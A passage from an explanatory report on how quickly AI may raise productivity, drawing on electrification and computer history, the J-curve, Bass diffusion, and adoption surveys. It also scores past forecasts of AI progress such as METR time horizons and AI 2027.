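The timing also has a mathematical explanation. David notes that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after it has passed 50% adoption. In a simple version, adopters save a fraction s of their costs and adoption follows a logistic curve. Productivity growth then peaks when the share of adopters reaches

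(1 − √(1 − s)) / s

which is 53% for a saving of 20% and 59% for a saving of 50%.

### Computers

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (source traced in Stand-Up Economist's *Solow's computer age quote*). Economists called this puzzle the Solow paradox.

One answer is that computers were not really everywhere. Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, lists among the common explanations that they made up a small share of the economy and of its capital. The economist Daniel Sichel put numbers on this for 1987 to 1993. Computer hardware earned about 0.9% of national income and grew 17% a year, while software earned 0.7% and grew 15%. Their contribution to annual growth was therefore about

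0.9 × 0.17 + 0.7 × 0.15 ≈ 0.26 percentage points

That is too little to stand out, even though computing power was growing very fast.

US productivity growth eventually rose from about 1.5% a year before 1995 to nearly 3% in the following decade, then fell back. David's comparison with electricity had suggested that it was too soon in 1990 to give up on computers. He warned against using the comparison to predict more than that, since nothing guaranteed a surge or determined when one would come.

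Triplett objected that computer prices had fallen far faster than electricity prices ever did, so the history of electrification was a poor guide to the speed of computerisation. David replied that the pace depended mostly on how easily firms could reorganise around the new technology. This disagreement matters even more for AI, whose costs are falling much faster than computer prices did. If David is right, falling costs will speed up adoption less than one might expect, because a cheaper model doesn't shorten the time an insurer needs to agree on new procedures.

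### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a business takes work, and official statistics mostly leave out what that work produces. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that this omission can make the statistics understate a technology's benefits at first and overstate them later.

Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units of goods a year. Employers then move some of them to redesigning jobs, training colleagues and tidying data. Each unit of this work raises the output of goods by 0.25 units in every later year. Statisticians count the goods but not the reorganisation.

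| Year | Work spent on reorganising | Measured output | Measured growth | Output including reorganisation | True growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 96 | −4.0% | 100 | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 95 | −1.0% | 101 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 6 | 96.5 | 1.6% | 102.5 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 4 | 100 | 3.6% | 104 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 2 | 103 | 3.0% | 105 | 1.0% |
| 6 | 0 | 105.5 | 2.4% | 105.5 | 0.5% |

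The number of workers never changes, so measured productivity moves with measured output. It falls at first because people have stopped making goods to work on the reorganisation, which isn't counted as output. It then rises quickly, partly because the reorganisation pays off and partly because people return to their old work. On a chart, the path looks like a J. Measured growth is fastest in years 4 and 5, when true growth is already levelling off or slowing.

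Total factor productivity is also misleading in the later years. Firms invested in the new procedures and skills, but statisticians don't count this capital as an input, so the return on it looks like a gain in efficiency that required no investment.

These hidden investments can be large. David reports that owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated hidden capital from share prices, reasoning that investors who value a company at more than its recorded assets must see other assets in it. After adjusting for the hidden capital that went with computer hardware and software, they estimated that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure.

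Share prices also reflect market power and optimism, so this method is hard to trust during an investment boom. In the J-curve, productivity growth is weak at first and strong later, so neither weak nor strong growth is evidence for the curve unless somebody has measured the reorganisation separately.

### The Bass model of adoption

Marketing researchers have studied the speed of adoption since the 1960s, usually with a model that Frank Bass published in 1969. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, review it and its many descendants. If F is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought a product, the share who buy it at any moment is

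dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

The first bracket is the people who have yet to buy. The parameter p is the rate at which they buy without any influence from earlier buyers, and q measures how strongly they imitate others. When p is very small, the result is close to a logistic curve. Sales peak after

ln(q/p) / (p + q) years

Early sales figures can't separate the size of a market from the pace of adoption, just as early points on an S-curve can't separate its ceiling from its midpoint. Suppose q is 0.4, p is 0.003 and a million people will eventually buy a product. Its sales peak after about 12 years. If a second product has the same q, a market ten times larger and a p ten times smaller, its sales peak after 18 years, at about ten times the level. After five years, the first product has about 46,200 buyers and the second has 47,700. Ordinary fluctuations in sales could easily hide that difference.

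In a famous 1966 forecast based on three years of data, Bass predicted that US sales of colour televisions would peak in 1968 at 6.7 million. Sales did peak that year, slightly below his figure, after the industry had built capacity for 14 million picture tubes. Krishnan, Feng and Jain (2023), who retell the story in *Peak sales time prediction in new product sales*, point out that a manager usually has only five to ten years of early data, so noise in a few years' figures can badly distort the forecast. In the 18 cases they examined, sales peaked between the seventh year (the Fitbit) and the twentieth (video recorders).

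Bass forecasts also tend to underestimate the size of the market. Van den Bulte and Lilien, in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (1997), found that the estimated size is often close to the number of people who have already bought. In their study of 12 innovations, every 10% increase in observed adoption raised the estimated market by about 5%. Simulations produced the same pattern even when the Bass model was exactly right, with the market underestimated by as much as 20%. More flexible versions of the model tended to give less stable estimates.

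The model describes first purchases, which are only part of AI's growth. A company that uses AI for a few letters can later use it for most of its work without changing the number of adopters.

### Decades or years

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2025 essay that AI will spread much as electricity and computers did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan writes that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades."

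"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing a method, developing useful products from it, deciding to use those products and reorganising work around them. A new model directly speeds up only the first stage. The later stages take time because people have to learn what the product can do, managers have to redesign jobs and regulators have to decide what is safe. Mistakes also do more harm in some fields than others, so hospitals and courts will wait for evidence that an advertising copywriter doesn't need.

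Narayanan and Kapoor argue that economic effects can lag even though hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots within a couple of years, because opening a chatbot is not the same as changing how one works. According to daily.dev's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their later guide to the essay says that meaningful integration takes time despite instant access.

People who expect faster change point out that AI needs no new wiring where it is used. Electrification required power stations, cables, motors and eventually new factories. AI runs in distant data centres and reaches customers through the phones and computers they already own. A business can also replace last year's model with this year's by changing a few lines of code, whereas a factory might keep a motor for 20 years.

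AI may also help with its own adoption. Coding agents can connect old databases, rewrite outdated programs and test the results, which is much of an IT department's work when a company installs a new system. Chatbots can train staff to use the new system.

How much AI can shorten the delay depends on what causes it. Suppose a company needs ten years to reorganise, with six years of technical work and four years of negotiation, approval and trial periods. If AI does the technical work ten times as fast, the total falls to 4.6 years. Doing it a thousand times as fast would save only about seven more months. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect think human decisions make up most of the delay, while their critics think technical work does.

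New companies could avoid some of those decisions by organising themselves around AI from the start, as the builders of new factories did with electricity. They would still need customers and licences, but they wouldn't have to persuade existing staff to close their own department.

The history of slow adoption also can't show that AI's effects will stay gradual. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies. Exponential growth looks gradual at first too, so slow progress so far adds little to Narayanan and Kapoor's other reasons for expecting gradual effects.

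### When an effect stands out

AI's effect on national productivity is roughly the share of work it affects multiplied by the average gain in that work. If AI saves 20% of the time in a tenth of all work, productivity rises by 2%. Spread over four years, that adds half a percentage point to annual growth.

Suppose AI adds 0.05 points to productivity growth this year, and this contribution triples every year. It reaches 0.5 points after

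ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

But economists might not notice it then, because productivity growth varies for many other reasons, such as recessions and changes in which industries are hiring. The next table assumes that annual growth typically differs from its trend by one percentage point, which is small compared with the differences since 2019, and that each year's difference is independent of the others.

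| Year | AI's contribution that year | Total AI effect so far | Typical random drift so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 points | 0.05% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.15 points | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 0.45 points | 0.65% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 1.35 points | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 4.05 points | 6.05% | 2.2% |

In year 3 the total effect is only as large as the usual drift, so a sceptic could still attribute it to chance, but by year 4 nobody could. Four percentage points of extra growth in one year would be extraordinary, however, and the tripling would have to end soon afterwards because AI can't affect more than 100% of work.

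An effect that levels off is much harder to detect. If AI's contribution rose to 0.5 points and stayed there, its cumulative effect would take about 16 years to reach twice the typical drift. Economists could disagree about AI throughout that period even while it steadily made the country richer.

Revisions make recent figures even less certain. On 5 November 2026 the US government estimated annualised productivity growth for the third quarter at 3.6% (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). A month later the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised the figure to 4.9%, the highest since 2020 (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). Growth over the full year was revised from 2.1% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*) to 2.4%. This 0.3-point revision is six times the starting contribution in the table.

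### Adoption surveys

Survey estimates of how many companies use AI vary widely. The US Census Bureau found that the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to nearly 10% in August 2025, or about 1.7× a year. The bureau then began asking about AI in any part of the business, and the share rose to around 18%. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that about 70% of their firms used it.

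The Census survey covers many tiny businesses, which explains some of the difference. The share of firms using AI is also a poor measure of how much they use it. The executives in the second survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and more than 80% of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The firms surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under 0.5% a year.

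The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming surveyed workers and found that Americans used generative AI in 5.7% of their working hours in August 2025, up from 4.1% nine months earlier, and that it saved time equal to 1.6% of all working hours. These figures are workers' own estimates, and the time saved raises national output only if people spend it on more work.

The share of firms using AI and the share of work hours spent using it both grew by roughly 1.5× to 1.7× a year, much more slowly than the AI labs' revenue. If AI's contribution to productivity growth rose by 1.6× a year, it would take almost five years to go from 0.05 to 0.5 percentage points, instead of two. But these surveys mostly predate the spread of coding agents in 2026, and an hour spent supervising several agents may save far more time than an hour with a chatbot.

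### Two readings of the productivity figures

In February 2026, Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that AI's effect on productivity had become visible. He estimated that US productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade. The government had also sharply reduced its estimate of how many jobs employers had added, though output kept growing. He thought the economy was moving from the investment stage of the J-curve to the stage when the investment produces gains.

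The same month, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, borrowed Solow's joke and said AI was everywhere except in the incoming economic data. He saw no sign of it in employment, productivity or inflation, or in profit margins outside the largest technology companies. Slok also thought a J-curve was possible, so the two men disagreed mainly about how far along the curve the economy was.

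The newer figures don't settle the argument, because the conclusion depends on which period they are compared with. Productivity grew 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. That is 0.9 percentage points above the Bureau of Labor Statistics' average of 1.5% a year from late 2007 to late 2019. But it is only 0.1 points above the 2.3% average since late 2019, a period that includes almost three years before ChatGPT.

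The third quarter alone looks more impressive, since output rose at an annualised rate of 4.9% while hours worked did not change. We would expect this if AI were doing more of the work, but it is only one quarter of data. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the year.

AI can raise gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of the economy, before it makes any of its users more productive. Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) estimates that spending on AI added 0.4 percentage points to US GDP growth in 2025 and expects it to add a similar amount in 2026. Building a data centre counts as output in the year the builders do the work, even if no one later puts it to good use. Strong growth may therefore be due to AI investment, but that contribution would disappear if the investment stopped rising.

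### Economists' forecasts

Most economists expect AI to speed up growth only moderately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports an October 2025 to February 2026 survey of 69 leading economists, 52 experts on AI industry and policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and US GDP growth of 2.5% a year. Official and private forecasters typically expect about 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

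The difference of 0.5 to 0.8 points would matter a great deal over a generation, but a difference of about that size takes many years to confirm. If these forecasts are right, economists may still be arguing in the 2030s about whether AI raised growth.

Respondents also considered a scenario in which AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks. The economists gave it a 14% chance and expected much larger effects if it happened. Their main forecast therefore depends on both how fast they expect AI to improve and how fast they think the economy can absorb it. Most of the answers came in before the surge in coding agents and AI revenue during 2026, which is more direct evidence about how fast AI is improving than about how fast the economy can absorb it.

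### Software, customer service and health care

National averages will probably show AI's effects later than individual industries do. The table applies the share-times-gain rule to three kinds of work. The wage shares are approximate, and the gains and adoption times are assumptions chosen to show how much each matters.

| Work | Share of US wages | Assumed gain | Total effect on national productivity | Assumed time to spread | Effect on annual growth |
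|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 2% | 50% | 1.0% | 2 years | 0.5 points |
| Customer service | 1.2% | 15% | 0.18% | 5 years | 0.04 points |
| Health care | 12% | 5% | 0.6% | 15 years | 0.04 points |

Software has the fewest obstacles because a programmer can install a coding agent in minutes, automatic tests catch many of its mistakes, and most programs need no regulator's approval. Even in software, people can misjudge the effect. In a randomised trial METR ran with 16 experienced developers in early 2025, AI tools made them 19% slower, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Today's agents are far better, but the trial is a good reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how much time they save.

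National statistics may also miss much of the gain in software. Statisticians value the programs a company writes for itself mainly by what they cost to write. If a team produces the same program with half the labour, the accounts may record less investment instead of higher productivity. The benefit then appears only when the software helps the company produce or sell something else.

AI's effects inside a company become visible sooner in customer service than in almost any other work, because call centres already record how many problems each person solves. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond used such records in *Generative AI at Work* (2025) to study more than 5,000 support agents. They found that an AI assistant raised problems solved per hour by 15% on average, with the largest gains among new and less skilled staff.

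Replacing agents entirely has been harder. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 people, but a year later it was recruiting human agents again because service quality had suffered. Even a complete success would barely change the national figures, since customer service is a small part of the economy. The statistics also leave out the time customers lose when a chatbot can't solve their problem.

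Health care is large enough to affect the national economy, but it has the most reasons to adopt AI slowly. Hospitals need to know who is liable for a mistake, insurers have to decide what they will pay for, and some benefits to patients take years to measure. A system that works in one hospital may fail in another. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, it missed two-thirds of the cases.

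Much of any improvement in American hospitals would be missing from the productivity figure that economists watch most closely. The US government calculates that figure for the nonfarm business sector, which excludes non-profit institutions, and a large share of the country's hospitals are non-profit.

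## How forecasts of AI trends have turned out

People who retell the history of solar panels or fibre mostly remember the bad forecasts. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested how well simple extrapolation works in ordinary cases. They gathered cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, industrial chemicals and Japanese beer, kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, and made the forecasts that someone could have made at the time.

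### Simple extrapolation on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond compared 6,391 forecasts of technology costs, made from every possible starting year, with what happened up to 20 years later. A forecast starting in 1970, for example, took the average yearly change in a technology's cost from 1965 to 1970 and assumed that it would continue from the 1970 level.

They assumed that costs change by a steady percentage each year plus a random shock, and that the effect of each shock lasts. If so, the forecast error, measured in natural logarithms, grows as follows:

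mean squared error / K² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of past yearly changes the forecaster uses, and K is the estimated size of a typical yearly shock. The τ term in the last bracket comes from new shocks, which add up even if the forecaster knows the trend exactly. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend, and it shrinks with longer records. The fraction in front accounts for uncertainty about K.

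The next table applies the last bracket to transistors, whose cost fell by about 39% a year with a K of 0.24. About two-thirds of outcomes should fall within the typical error.

| Years ahead | Expected fall in cost | Typical error, 5 years of data | Typical error, 16 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6× | 1.3× | 1.3× |
| 5 | 12× | 2.1× | 1.8× |
| 10 | 148× | 3.7× | 2.6× |

Forecast errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula implies, but the mean squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts, because years of fast or slow progress tended to cluster. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in either direction up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs fell slightly more slowly than predicted, though few records were long enough to test this.

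Faster-improving technologies were also less predictable. Farmer and Lafond's fitted line implies a year-to-year volatility, K, of about 0.86 for a technology that triples every year. With five years of data, the typical forecast error is then about 2.5-fold one year ahead and 15-fold five years ahead. At that growth rate, those errors equal only about ten months and two and a half years of progress.

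These figures may be too optimistic for a new technology. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose costs rose, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known to exclude them. The sample also covers costs, not what a technology can do, and its fastest case, DNA sequencing, improved only about 2.3× a year.

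Knowing how much of a product people have made doesn't help much in forecasting its cost. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared extrapolating costs over time with using Wright's law, which ties falling costs to cumulative production. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

### Forecasts of time horizons

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon METR measured on software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year. She put a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance on more than about 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Extending the old trend gave a little under 20 hours, and she raised that slightly because growth might have sped up.

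Within two months, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours and had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. She now guessed the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

METR's November update estimated GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about 40 hours. The January forecast was therefore about 1.7 times too low, and unless another model has a much longer horizon, the March guess was at least 2.5 times too high. Neither ratio is exact, because METR changed its tasks during the year. ErnestScribbler also found that taking people's failed attempts into account would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. Still, the January forecast's error was smaller than the typical one-year error that Farmer and Lafond's results imply for a quantity that triples every year.

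The choice of growth rate mattered more than the arithmetic. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, from August 2025, gave three doubling times for different periods. The table starts from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and applies each doubling time over the 13 months until GPT-6 Astra.

| Doubling time | Period it came from | Forecast for September 2026 |
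|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Long-run trend | 8 hours |
| 185 days | 2024 | 10 hours |
| 135 days | 2025 up to August | 17 hours |

All three forecasts were too low, and the one based on the longest record was the worst. Farmer and Lafond, by contrast, found that errors shrank as they used more years of data, up to 16. Long records help when the growth rate is steady, but the growth in METR's time horizons sped up.

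Greenblatt had also considered arguments that progress would be much faster and might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. He concluded that this hadn't happened. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months later.

### Schrittwieser's two trends

In September 2025, Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, extended two trends in a post called *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He used METR's chart to predict that models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. The other trend came from GDPval, an OpenAI test in which experienced professionals compare AI work with human work without knowing which is which. He predicted that at least one model would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026.

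Opus 4.6 passed the first predicted level in February 2026, a few months early, although its horizon was only about seven hours when publicly available tasks were excluded. Even a horizon at the predicted level does not mean that a model can work alone all day. On GDPval, the best model had won or tied just under half of its comparisons when Schrittwieser wrote. OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so by that measure the second prediction came true a year early.

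GDPval results are weaker evidence about whole jobs, because GDPval gives a model complete instructions and the files it needs, while employees often have to work out what the task is. Schrittwieser's third prediction, that models will frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027, is not yet due.

### Forecasting tournaments

Tournaments provide a fairer test because the organisers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June 2022. He published the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In*.

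| Benchmark | Median forecast | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising deliberately altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Forecasters badly underestimated progress in mathematics and slightly overestimated progress on altered images. The size of the mathematics error depended partly on timing, because Google published the top-scoring model in the last days before the deadline.

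The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 and later scored its short-term questions. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on earlier questions, had given AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field had given it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. Both groups had expected much slower progress.

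### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known detailed forecast erred in the other direction. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI fully automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later.

Parts of the scenario soon looked too fast. In August 2025, commenters under tdo's post in *tdko's Shortform* compared it with new results. In the scenario, models would score 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of that month, but the best actual score was about 75%. One commenter read the scenario's chart as predicting a four-hour horizon at 80% success by the end of the year. GPT-5's horizon at that success rate was 25 minutes. Even at 50% success, the best model's horizon was under five hours at the end of the year.

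In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, progress fell about three months behind the scenario over the nine months from April to December 2025. The estimate depended on how they combined the predictions, since averaging the individual predictions gave 75%. A preliminary update in July, with more data, also gave about 75%.

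The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, had moved its dates later and then earlier. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo had moved his median date to mid-2028.

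Two of Kokotajlo's changes show how sensitive such dates are to their assumptions. He shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and cut the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one. If the present horizon is one hour, a working year of about 2,000 hours is 11 doublings away. On a steady exponential, the shorter doubling time brings the date forward by more than 16 months, and the lower requirement brings it forward by about six.

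Nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to count as an automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that perhaps no finite time horizon is enough. They therefore began to rely more on how much AI speeds up software engineers, and their forecast dates became only slightly earlier.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their forecast sharply in November, after METR's study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. With such a system, a company would prefer using AI alone to having a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

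Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold. This is about the speed-up expected if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. They estimate that this is five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%.

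Such a surprise can mean the model was wrong, the measurement was wrong, or both. METR warned that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues' forecasting methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but most of these methods rely on evidence from Anthropic, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. It is too early to tell how accurate the new forecast is.

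### Benchmarks and work inside the labs

Naam argues that extrapolations from benchmarks are already far too high for real research. He uses models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate their METR time horizons at 80% success, then compares these with the lengths of internal tasks on which OpenAI's and Google's agents succeed 80% of the time.

For matched models, the converted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The leading model of early September had a converted horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must have been about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

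OpenAI's figures come from a November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives results for tasks of two lengths.

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
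| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates at least doubled in seven months, yet these figures are consistent with Naam's complaint about slow growth. Fitting METR's type of curve to them suggests that OpenAI's internal 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 10 minutes, doubling roughly every five months, while the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes. Two data points for each month can't determine a curve precisely, especially for tasks much shorter than two hours, but the 80% estimate is close to Naam's 12 minutes.

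One of the three objections Naam lists to his own comparison is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may not be the ideal measure. The conversion adds uncertainty, but a large gap remains without it. METR's own 50% horizon for GPT-6 Astra is about 18 times as long as the 2 hours 10 minutes estimated here for OpenAI's internal work.

Even if Anthropic is far ahead, its lead can't explain the gaps of 33 and 41 times, because those compare each company's models with their own expected performance. The lead could, however, make forecasts for Anthropic more accurate than forecasts for OpenAI or Google.

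The third objection, that some tasks are impossible, is stronger. Suppose 15% of the tasks researchers give agents are impossible, perhaps because the idea behind them is wrong. An agent must then complete 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. With a success curve like GPT-5's, this would cut the 80% horizon to less than a fifth of its length, but would shorten the 50% horizon by only about a third. Naam's choice of 80% may therefore exaggerate the gap.

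The time people need for a task can also differ between the two settings. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in unfamiliar code as the people who maintained it. If OpenAI's estimates assume researchers who know the code, a task estimated at one hour could count as a whole day or more on METR's scale. This might explain much of the gap in levels, but not why the 80% horizon grew so slowly.

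Agents' success rates also varied widely by kind of work. OpenAI put the rate at 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. METR's November update found a similar weakness in work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

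These results make OpenAI's success with its own target harder to interpret. In autumn 2025 the company set a goal to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It announced that September, in an earlier report also called *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had met the goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. That result is consistent with the announcement if people choose suitable tasks and step in when needed, but then a system can qualify as an intern while still needing a lot of supervision.

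### Where the errors came from

Forecasts of benchmark scores and time horizons made about a year ahead were more often too low than too high, mostly because forecasters underestimated the growth rate. They relied on older, slower trends or expected less improvement than the trends implied. OpenAI's forecast of its 2023 revenue and analysts' early forecasts of cloud companies' 2026 investment were also too low.

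*AI 2027* and Cotra's March guess show that assuming faster growth doesn't reliably make forecasts accurate. *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of measurable progress in 2025, but if METR is right, AI began to speed up research sooner than the scenario predicted. A forecast can therefore overestimate progress on a benchmark while underestimating the effect that the benchmark is supposed to predict.

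Naam's evidence concerns the link between AI's measured time horizon and the work it can do. People who treat a 40-hour time horizon as the ability to do a week of any researcher's work will expect too much of AI, even if they forecast the growth rate exactly.

Predictions that growth was about to stop have done badly so far. Opus 4.6 far exceeded the ceiling implied by an S-curve that researchers fitted in February 2026. But none of the main AI trends has ended yet, so we can't tell whether anyone can predict the end of one.

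There are also fewer independent tests than forecasts, because Cotra, Schrittwieser and the AI Futures Project all used METR's chart. When time horizons began growing faster, their forecasts based on the older trend all became too low at once.

Revenue will provide a more independent test of when growth slows. A forecast that Anthropic will have $2 trillion of revenue in 2030 already assumes a sharp slowdown. Reaching that level from a run rate of $65 billion in July 2026 would take growth of about 2.4× a year, much slower than the sevenfold increase in the first seven months of 2026. Marcus mocks the forecast as an example of the "trillion pound baby fallacy", the mistake of assuming that an infant will keep growing at its early rate, but the forecast doesn't assume that. It may still be too high, because $2 trillion is nearly 2% of today's world economy.
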